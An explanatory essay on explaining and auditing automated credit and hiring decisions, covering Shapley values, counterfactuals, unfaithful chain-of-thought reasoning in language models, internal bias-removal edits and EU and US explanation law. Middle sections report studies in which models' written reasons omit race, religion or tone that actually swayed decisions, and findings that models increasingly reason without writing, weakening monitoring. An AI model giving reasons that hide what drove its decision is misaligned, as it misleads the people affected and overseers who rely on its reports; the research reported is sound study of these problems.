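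These shares are easy to misread. Postcode's share is 30 points, but ignoring postcodes would lower the applicant's score by 40, from 50 to 10. The two figures differ because income and postcode add 20 of the 50 points only in combination, and the method splits those 20 evenly between them. A different model, in which income alone added 20 points, postcode alone added 30 and the two together added 50, would produce the same shares.

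Thirty inputs have more than a billion possible combinations, so in practice programs estimate the shares. One fast version trains a second neural network to do this. A lender using it faces the problem Durán and Jongsma described, because it relies on one program nobody can follow to explain another.

### Does the postcode stand in for race?

The applicant, or her regulator, might care less about the size of the postcode's share than about whether the postcode stands in for race. The shares of 20 and 30 don't show this. Suppose lenders use this model in two cities. In the first, a minority makes up 90% of the people in the low-scoring postcodes and 10% of those in the high-scoring ones. In the second, both sets of postcodes have the same racial mix. The four scores and the Shapley shares are identical in both cities, but the postcode works largely against a minority only in the first. To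 tell the cities apart, an auditor needs data on who lives where, which the Shapley calculation doesn't use.

Adding race to the list of inputs doesn't settle the question either. Suppose a model ignores race and gives everyone south of the river 80% and everyone north of it 60%. Equal numbers apply from each side, so the average is 70%. As before, 90% of northerners and 10% of southerners belong to a minority. A northern applicant from the minority gets 60%. The lender asks how much of the 10-point gap between her figure and the average is due to her race.

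The answer depends on what "race alone" means, since the model can't run without a postcode. One version of the method averages the score over applicants who share the known entry. Nine in ten minority applicants live in the north, so knowing only her race lowers the expected score to 62%, which is 8 points below average. Knowing her postcode lowers it by the full 10 points, with or without her race. Race therefore gets (8 + 0)/2 = 4 points of the drop, and postcode gets (10 + 2)/2 = 6. Another version fills in the missing postcode at random from all applicants, whatever their race. Race alone then changes nothing, so race gets 0 points and postcode gets 10.

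Both versions follow Shapley's rule. The first gives race 4 points because race is associated with postcode, and the second gives it 0 because the model never uses race. A lender that chooses the second version can therefore truthfully report that race counted for nothing, even though its model puts most minority applicants 20 points below most others. A regulator who wants to compare lenders would have to specify which version to use.

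Deck and colleagues think explanations that highlight traits like race or gender give little information about fairness. These traits are often correlated with other entries in the data, and whether a system may use them at all depends on the setting. A doctor may have good reason to consider a patient's sex in a diagnosis, but a lender has no good reason to consider an applicant's.

### What would have changed the result

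A counterfactual explanation avoids the question of credit. In the standard version, which Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, a program searches for a changed file x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real file, f(x′) is the model's estimate for the changed file x′, and y′ is the estimate she needs, 90%. The first part penalises missing the target, and the second penalises large changes to the file. A higher λ gives more weight to hitting the target.

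Usually, any of several changes would be enough. Perhaps our applicant could reach 90% by clearing $4,000 of debt or by earning $9,000 more a year. Which change counts as smaller depends on how d compares a dollar of debt with a dollar of income, and the programmer has to choose that comparison. Later methods offer the applicant several routes, or only routes that pass through combinations of entries that real people have. Others are designed to predict what else would change along the way. If she pays off her debts from her savings, for example, a model that also uses savings may lower her score.

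A big advantage of counterfactuals over LIME and Shapley values is that nobody has to trust an approximation. The lender can run the changed file through the model and see whether it passes. The result holds only for the current model, though, so the applicant may clear her $4,000 and find that the lender has since retrained it.

Regulators could also use counterfactuals to compare how a lender treats different groups. They could take refused applicants with the same incomes and debts on both sides of the river, and find out how much debt each would have to clear. If northerners need to clear $6,000 on average and southerners $3,000, the lender is asking twice as much of northerners. Approval rates alone would miss this gap, since they could be the same on both sides. One of Popoola and Sheppard's requirements for fair explanations is that groups face equal demands of this kind. To make this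 comparison, though, the regulator still has to know who belongs to which group.

### How much an explanation can prove

People can build systems so that explanation tools hide a bias, and a regulator therefore shouldn't rely only on explanations that the company supplies.

Popoola and Sheppard go much further, calling post hoc methods "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model reasons fairly. By fair reasoning they mean that, among people alike in every relevant respect, the explanations don't depend on which group someone belongs to. In their example, a model approves two loan applicants who differ only in their group, but it penalises one more for her debts and rewards the other more for his income.

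Suppose a model gives a man 12 points for his income and deducts 4 for his debts, but gives a woman with the same income and debts 14 points and deducts 6. Both score 8, so comparing their scores doesn't reveal the difference in treatment. If their debts and the deductions doubled, he would score 4 and she would score 2. An explanation could alert an auditor to the difference immediately, while an output test would find it only by trying files with heavier debts.

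The survey's argument that no post hoc method can certify fairness applies to methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. It claims that for any such method, some fair model and some unfair model would produce the same explanations for all the files the auditor examines. The survey only sketches a proof, which relies on earlier demonstrations that people had fooled explanation tools. It also describes one of these, a 2020 paper by Anders and colleagues, inconsistently. The introduction credits the paper with an impossibility proof, but a later section calls it "vulnerability demonstrations". Demonstrating that a method can fail is much weaker than proving that no such method could succeed.

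It is still true that nobody who has seen a model's answers to some files can be certain about its answers to all the others. But this limits output tests as much as explanations, so it is no reason to prefer the tests. An auditor can also get good evidence without certainty. Suppose the lender commits to its model in advance, as Kroll and colleagues proposed, and the auditor checks the explanations for 3,000 randomly chosen real applications. If she finds no false ones, she can be 95% confident that no more than about one explanation in a thousand is false.

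The limit doesn't apply to a scorecard, which is a points table that anyone can read directly. Popoola and Sheppard list five requirements for fair explanations. They think scorecards can meet four and partly meet the fifth, which is that all groups can understand and use what they are told.

They also warn that approximations like LIME's may be less faithful for minorities. A model may behave less regularly where it had few examples to learn from, and a straight line then fits it less well. A regulator could check this by testing how often the predictions in the lender's letters are correct for each group. If they were correct 95% of the time for southerners and 80% for northerners, the lender would be giving northerners worse information, even if it made its loan decisions fairly.

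### Reasons that a language model writes

If the lender uses a language model, explanations seem to be available without extra work. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, and the lender could read this text or pass it on to the applicant.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rephrasing it, and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer never changes, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this work, cites a comparison in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. But the comparison covered only one kind of influence, a user hinting at the answer they want.

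Hiring is a harder test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen real résumés, changing only the signs of race or gender. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, four models that anyone can download showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. When the prompt also included a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap for one of these models, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models that answered only yes or no developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

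When the commercial models had to reason in writing before deciding, the gap disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had another model read it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also looked at Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained to reason, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Changing the race or gender flipped its decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning mentioned neither trait in any of those cases.

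*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in lending, using a program that doesn't require anyone to guess the bias beforehand. The program has a language model read 30 sample applications and suggest factors that might sway a decision. For each factor, it then writes two versions of each application, one with more of the factor and one with less, and runs both through the model under test. It reports the factor if decisions shift by more than chance would explain and the model's reasoning cites the factor in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

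They tried this on seven models with 2,500 invented loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when one added sentence gave them a minority religion rather than a majority one. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, its reasoning was that the applicant's debts were too high for his income in one version and that his good credit outweighed them in the other. Either explanation would have looked sensible in a letter. Gemma 3 27B approved applications written in a formal tone 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones, a difference few auditors would have thought to check for.

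The written reasoning was of some use. The method discarded many other factors because the models did mention them, and Grok 4.1 Fast openly discussed applicants' likely ethnicity far more often than the other models did. An unmentioned factor also isn't necessarily unfair. The method missed 6 of the 40 biases that the researchers secretly planted in a model, and it can't find a factor that the first model never suggests.

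Training a model to reason may not help much here. Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model with a version of it that had only ordinary training, and found the same number of unmentioned biases in both. That seems to conflict with the comparison in *Lie to Me*, but the tasks were quite different. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful when a model can't reach the answer without it, as in difficult mathematics. With a résumé, a model can easily accept or reject it first and find respectable reasons afterwards.

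Researchers found all these biases through paired tests of outputs, and anyone who read only the written reasons would have missed them. For language models, then, this evidence favours testing results over collecting explanations.

### Looking inside the model and changing it

Karvonen and Marks also examined a language model's internal representations, which no output test can do. The model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers. They fed it texts about Black and white people, averaged the lists for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that roughly tracks race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

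They then edited the numbers while the model was running, at every layer and for every word or part of a word. If texts about one group average +4 along the race direction and texts about the other average −2, the edit sets every text to the midpoint, +1, so this direction no longer distinguishes the groups.

In the four downloadable models, the gaps typically fell to less than 1 point and always stayed below 2.5 points. The models lost little general ability. On a broad test of knowledge, three of them scored 0.1 to 1.1 points lower, and Gemma 3 12B scored 3.7 points lower. In settings where there had been no bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

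The edit also helps show whether a model is responding to race or to something associated with it, which outputs alone leave open. In the earlier example, a lender's higher price for a Howard University graduate could have reflected either race or the university's entrance scores and later incomes. Karvonen and Marks faced a similar question when models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. When they made the edit using a race direction found from unrelated texts that signalled race in other ways, the preference largely went away. This is fairly good evidence that the models were responding to race and not just to the quality of the college.

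A lender could use such an edit only if it had access to the model's internal numbers, which rules out most commercial models. It would also have to know which trait to look for. Karvonen and Marks covered only Black and white candidates and men and women, and their prompts typically left out detailed job descriptions. They also needed paired output tests to show that the edit had worked.

### Reasoning that nobody writes down

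Written reasoning may become a poorer guide as models improve. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties people rely on to oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

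One of these properties is that models need to write out their working to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Earlier models had managed problems of at most about 6 minutes. Deciding on a loan application is surely easier, so a model this capable could make the decision before it writes anything.

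In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) expect the trend to continue. They found that the better a model predicts text after its initial training, the better it reasons without writing anything down.

Reading the reasoning is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that it was substantially more effective than watching only a model's actions and final answers in almost every setting studied. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power. But the paper studied oversight in general, where a model may well write down what it is about to do. A preference for formal English is different because it can tip a decision without being a step in the argument.

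### What people do with explanations

Even a faithful explanation helps only if someone receives it and can use it. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanation methods, based on interviews with about 30 people. Most of the organisations used the methods internally. Engineers checked whether a model's results made sense and whether it had picked up misleading patterns, but the people affected rarely saw the explanations. The interviewees worried about privacy and found it hard to produce good explanations quickly enough. Above all, their organisations weren't clear about what the explanations were for.

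In another study from that year, 20 designers at IBM said the available methods largely fell short of what users expected. Both studies are old and show how companies behaved when few had to give explanations, so they don't rule out that applicants can benefit from them.

There is some evidence that explanations help people use advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews, people who had answered wrongly accepted the program's correction somewhat more often if they saw explanations, though they still rejected most corrections. The task did not involve fairness, so a loan officer shown similar explanations might follow good estimates more often and still overlook a bias.

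Explanations help people judge fairness only if people who read them think worse of unfair systems than of fair ones. Deck and colleagues point out that people can perceive a system as fair when it fails the formal tests. So if a lender surveyed refused applicants and found that those who got a detailed letter felt more fairly treated, this would not show that the lender is fair. If letters from fair and unfair lenders leave applicants equally content, the letters don't help applicants judge fairness, even if they improve satisfaction.

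Deck and colleagues, drawing on their earlier survey of the subject, think that hopes for explainable AI as a cure for unfairness often remain vague or unfulfilled. They list eight kinds of fairness and ask people to say which one an explanation is meant to serve, rather than concluding that explanations are useless. The letter that lets our applicant dispute an old debt serves one kind, while a report that helps the lender's engineers find biased labels serves another, and neither can replace the other.

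### Faults that people found by reading

Explanations have the best record at exposing factors that nobody thought to test. If the doctors in Caruana's study had not been able to read one of the models, they would not have noticed that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. The model that detected snow instead of wolves would have kept passing its tests as long as the test pictures of wolves had snow in them. The engineers in the 2020 study were looking for patterns of this kind.

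The people affected by a system sometimes find its faults. In 2020, students in England learned that an algorithm had set their grades partly from their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools, and they protested in cities around the country. The rule was simple enough for them to understand and object to without an explanation of each grade.

*From Explaining to Diagnosing*, by Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, describes another readable rule, a model that Austria's public employment service designed to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. The model explicitly counted being a woman, having care responsibilities and not being a European citizen against a person. A paired test could have found the effect of gender, but anyone who read the weights could see it without one.

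It is harder to tell from an explanation what to do about a bias. Fahimi and colleagues want explanations to help people distinguish two kinds. In the first, inequality has distorted the data so that they describe people wrongly, and the organisation can fix its system. In the second, the data correctly describe an unjust world. If Austrian employers discriminate against women, women's chances of finding work really are lower, and correcting the data won't change that. A negative weight for women would look the same in both cases. Fahimi and colleagues admit that the line between the two kinds isn't always clear, and that a diagnosis also depends on whether organisations provide explanations and whether the people who get them have the means to act.

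The weight doesn't even show whether the model harmed a particular woman. The Austrian service planned to support only people whose chances of finding work were between 25% and 66%. It expected those above that range to find work by themselves and those below it to fail even with support. Suppose the model subtracts 4 percentage points for being a woman. A woman who would otherwise have had 27% drops to 23% and loses support, while one who would have had 68% drops to 64% and gains it. An explanation saying that her gender lowered her estimated chance would be faithful in both cases, but only the first woman would have reason to complain that her gender had deprived her of the service's help.

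## What the law requires to be explained

Few legal systems have chosen between auditing AI systems and explaining their decisions. The EU's AI Act sets rules for how companies build high-risk systems and gives people a right to an explanation. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, and until 2026 federal lending rules also let regulators act on a lender's results alone. These laws cover different decisions, and our applicant would learn much more under some than under others.

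### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman, known in court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that sells automated credit assessments, had rated her a bad risk. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about how it had assessed her. The firm went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

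The company had sent CK a score showing that her credit was very good, and said that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic facts about her. Like Joseph, whose bank refused him a card despite his excellent FICO score, she was given no explanation of the bad score.

In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled against the firm. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, declined because it thought the firm had already complied, although the firm had sent CK nothing new. She sued again, and a Viennese court asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose. The expert listed the data the firm had used about her, its mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had calculated by the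 same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much of this was required under EU law. The Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won her first case.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

The case depended on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. When a company makes an important decision about someone using only automated means, Article 15 lets that person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

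Lawyers had argued about this phrase since before the GDPR took effect in 2018. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the law would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it wouldn't. They pointed out that the GDPR mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its non-binding preamble, and they thought Article 15 required only a general description of the system. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if people can use it, for instance to contest a decision.

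The Court's reasoning was close to Selbst and Powles's. The GDPR lets people contest automated decisions and give their own point of view, and the Court thought they couldn't properly do either without understanding the reasons for a decision. It concluded that Article 15 gives them "a genuine right to an explanation".

The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach her result. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. It also held that a company must give an explanation even if its system is complicated.

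The Court therefore agrees with critics of explanation that a step-by-step account is of little use to the person affected. The critics tend to conclude that she doesn't need an explanation, but the Court concluded that the company must give her a better one.

For example, the Court suggested that in credit scoring, a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, the kind Wachter had helped to propose. Our lender could tell the applicant that she would have passed with $4,000 less debt. That might not be enough, though, because the Court also wants her to understand which of her data the lender used, and she wouldn't learn from it that her postcode had counted against her.

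The word "actually" also rules out some letters. Babic and colleagues would let a lender justify a refusal with sound reasons that may have played no part in it, which might be useful but wouldn't meet this duty. A LIME explanation would arguably fail too if it wrongly predicted how the model would treat the applicant with lower debts. In CK's case, if the Viennese court confirmed that the firm had told her one result and used another, the firm would have to explain the difference.

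### Secrets and false explanations

The Viennese judges had asked for more than this. They saw clear signs that the firm had given CK false information, and they worried that the right would be useless if companies could invent an explanation that nobody could check. The Court didn't give her a right to the formula and other people's scores. It said that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

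Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled out such a blanket rule. An authority or court that holds the formula could also check whether a company's letter is true, much as Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed. But it would see the formula only if the company claimed secrecy or somebody complained. Otherwise, a plausible but false letter could easily go unnoticed.

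The right also covers only decisions that a company makes solely by automated means. The Court read this broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. Producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains. The phone company therefore couldn't have avoided the rule just by buying its scores from someone else. Our lender refuses everyone below 90%, so the GDPR would clearly cover it in Europe. The GDPR might not cover it if a loan officer weighed the estimate against other evidence and sometimes overruled it.

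The 2026 amendment to the AI Act doesn't change this part of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed rewording the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. Under the new wording, a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act's own right to an explanation could help applicants whose cases a loan officer decides. *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers anyone who faces a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, hiring or public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, though she doesn't have to prove the harm before asking for an explanation.

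The organisation that used the system must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This may be less than the GDPR requires. A lender could say that its officer considered the model's estimate alongside her file, and that her debts and missed payments were the main reasons for refusing her. The lender might not have to explain how the model calculated the 83%, although a court could decide that an explanation without this detail isn't meaningful.

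Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already give the same right. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR. Since the Court's ruling, that seems likely for fully automated decisions. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by contrast, treats Article 86 as an important win. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, campaigned for it and wants explanations good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively.

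On paper, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date, but it is hard to say whether anyone can use it yet. The amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendment kept the general start date except for provisions with dates of their own, and Article 86 has none.

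But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. A lender could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk before then, so nobody can yet invoke the right. This seems the more natural reading, though courts don't have to accept it.

The amended Act applies to high-risk systems in use before the December 2027 date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This limit covers the whole Act, so it seems to include the right to an explanation in Article 86. A lender that launched its model in 2026 and didn't significantly change its design might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under the Act. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their systems don't change.

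### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to notify applicants of a decision, normally within 30 days of a complete application. A refused applicant gets either the reasons or notice that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the reasons must be specific and must be the ones the lender relied on. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The rule has no exception for complicated models, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, stressed in 2022.

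These notices show that lenders can give individual reasons on a very large scale, but the reasons can be brief. The official commentary on the rule suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short. Our applicant might read "late payments" and "level of debt" without learning how much either mattered or what would have got her the loan.

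The lender also has some choice in how it picks the reasons. Under the commentary, it can compare the applicant with those who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose the lender used a points table and gave her 20 points for her payment record and 15 for her debts.

| | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 32 | 24 |
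| Debts | 15 | 20 | 23 |

She fell furthest behind on her payment record, by 12 points, when compared with people who just passed, and on debts, by 8, when compared with everyone. With 30 entries in her file, the choice of comparison group could change which four reasons she sees. Either notice would be lawful and would truthfully name things that lowered her score.

For nearly 50 years, the same regulation also provided for a test of outputs. Under this "effects test", a rule could be unlawful if it harmed one group more than others without a good enough justification, even if nobody meant to discriminate. This is known as disparate impact, and a regulator could have challenged our lender's use of postcodes on this ground. The CFPB removed the test in April 2026, and *12 CFR Part 1002*, its page on the regulation, now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact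 liability. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

The change took effect on 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency's reading of the Act. Mortgage applicants may also be able to bring disparate-impact claims under a separate housing law, since the Supreme Court accepted such claims under that law in 2015.

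None of these changes removed the duty to give reasons. For now, a lender must still tell each woman it refuses why it did so, but the CFPB won't treat a large gap between men and women as a violation in itself. This combination is awkward if Kroll is right that refusal letters can't reveal such a gap. In May the CFPB also stopped requiring small-business lenders to report their reasons for refusals, so regulators will have less data for finding patterns in them.

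### Scores that teachers couldn't check

American courts have also considered secret scores under the Constitution, which requires the government to follow a fair procedure before taking away someone's liberty or property, which can include a public job.

Houston's school district scored teachers with a program, made by the private company SAS, that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district could end a teacher's contract because of low scores. SAS kept the program secret even from the district, which didn't check the scores. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores from the limited information available. The district also couldn't easily correct one teacher's score, because that meant rerunning the analysis, which could change everyone else's.

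In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores, even though they had not proved the scores wrong. He rejected their separate argument that the scores were too unreliable for any rational use, since the Constitution lets governments use quite imprecise methods. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

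A short letter of reasons wouldn't have met this complaint, because the teachers' expert needed the data and the calculation to find a coding mistake. That is close to a step-by-step account, and CK's expert asked for much the same. Such an account can therefore be valuable to a specialist working for applicants, though it is useless to most applicants themselves. But the judge didn't think SAS had to reveal its secrets. If a secret program denied teachers a fair procedure, the remedy was for the district to stop using it that way.

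In *State v. Loomis*, decided a year earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had been more tolerant of secret scoring. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report that rated him a high risk on COMPAS, the proprietary tool that Rudin and Chouldechova later examined. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score without knowing how the tool weighed its inputs. The court replied that he could at least check his own answers and criminal record. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS as long as the score didn't decide the sentence, and it required written warnings, including that the weights are secret and that studies have questioned whether the tool overrates the risk of minority offenders.

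A warning that a tool may overstate the risk posed by Black defendants doesn't help the judge much, because he still can't tell whether it overstated this defendant's risk, or by how much. He is in the same position as the loan officer who doesn't know how many points the applicant lost for missed payments.

In Houston a score could largely decide whether a teacher kept her job, while in Wisconsin the judge was supposed to have sufficient reasons for the sentence apart from the score. People who have seen a high-risk score probably cannot set it aside completely. Neither case would help our applicant, because these constitutional rules bind governments, not private lenders.

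### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk AI systems and to assess the systems' impact every year. It never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which mostly requires companies to inform people and keeps some of the 2024 law's requirements to explain. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops both the duty of care and the yearly assessments, so companies no longer face much of the auditing that the 2024 law would have required.

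Colorado's new law is due to apply from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. The law covers lending, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. A company that uses an automated system to help refuse someone must send them, within 30 days, a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it. The person can then ask for the system's name and the kinds and sources of data it used. They can also have false data corrected and ask a human to reconsider, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

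The reviewer must not simply defer to the system, and must know the principal factors behind its output. Colorado's law doesn't expressly require the company to tell the applicant those factors, so she might have to argue her case to someone who knows more about the reasons than she does. By 1 January, the state's attorney general must adopt rules, which may specify some of what the notices must contain. A lender can use its federal refusal notice as the Colorado notice if it also contains what Colorado requires.

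Companies can withhold trade secrets, but must tell the person they have done so. Unlike in the EU, they don't have to show the secret to a court or regulator first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

The law also excludes tools used solely to summarise information for human review. A recruiter who rejected an applicant after reading a slanted summary, like those in *Bias in the Tails*, might therefore owe the applicant no notice.

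California's privacy agency completed rules in September 2025 that require both kinds of evidence. Companies that use automated tools for important decisions must assess the risks to people's privacy. They must also tell a person, on request, how the tool processed her information to produce its output and how they used that output. The rules gave companies already using such tools until 1 January 2027 to start providing this information. The rules cover only tools that replace or largely replace human judgement, so a company has a reason to insist that its staff still decide, as employers did in New York.

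On paper, the explanation California requires is closer to the European one than any other in American law. Our applicant might not get it, though, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that a federal financial privacy law already covers, including most of what people give a bank when they apply for a loan. So she could learn more about why software rejected her for a job than about why it refused her a mortgage.

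### What the applicant would get

The applicant could complain that her file lists a debt she has already paid off, that the lender put too much weight on payments she missed while in hospital, or that it refuses women more often than similar men.

| | The old debt | The missed payments | A gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A copy of her data and a right to correct them | How the lender used them, and perhaps what difference they made | Nothing about other applicants |
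| Article 86, once usable | Mentioned if it was a main element | Mentioned if they were a main element | Nothing about other applicants |
| US refusal notice | Named if it was a main reason | Named, but not how much they counted | Nothing, and the CFPB no longer accepts the gap as a violation |
| Colorado, from 2027 | A way to see and correct her data | The model's role, and a human review if commercially reasonable | Nothing about other applicants |
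| California | Probably little from a bank | Probably little from a bank | Nothing about other applicants |

The last column is almost empty because explanation rights concern one person's case. In the EU, she could take a suspected gap to an equality body, which can use the AI Act's audit records. The EU's two sets of rules have different purposes, so a lender could satisfy one and still break the other.

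None of these explanation rights requires the lender to show that its reasons are good. If the model took off points for her postcode, the GDPR would let her find out, but the lender wouldn't have to justify the practice when it told her. She would need to rely on discrimination law or persuade someone to change the decision.

A loan applicant who missed payments because she was in hospital has a better chance of changing a refusal if the lender must consider her explanation. Under the GDPR, she can demand that a person at the lender review an automated refusal and hear about her hospital stay. Colorado would give her a similar right, except where such a review isn't commercially reasonable. The refusal notice required by US federal law carries no right of appeal, so she could learn that she was refused because of the missed payments, write back to explain them, and get no reply.
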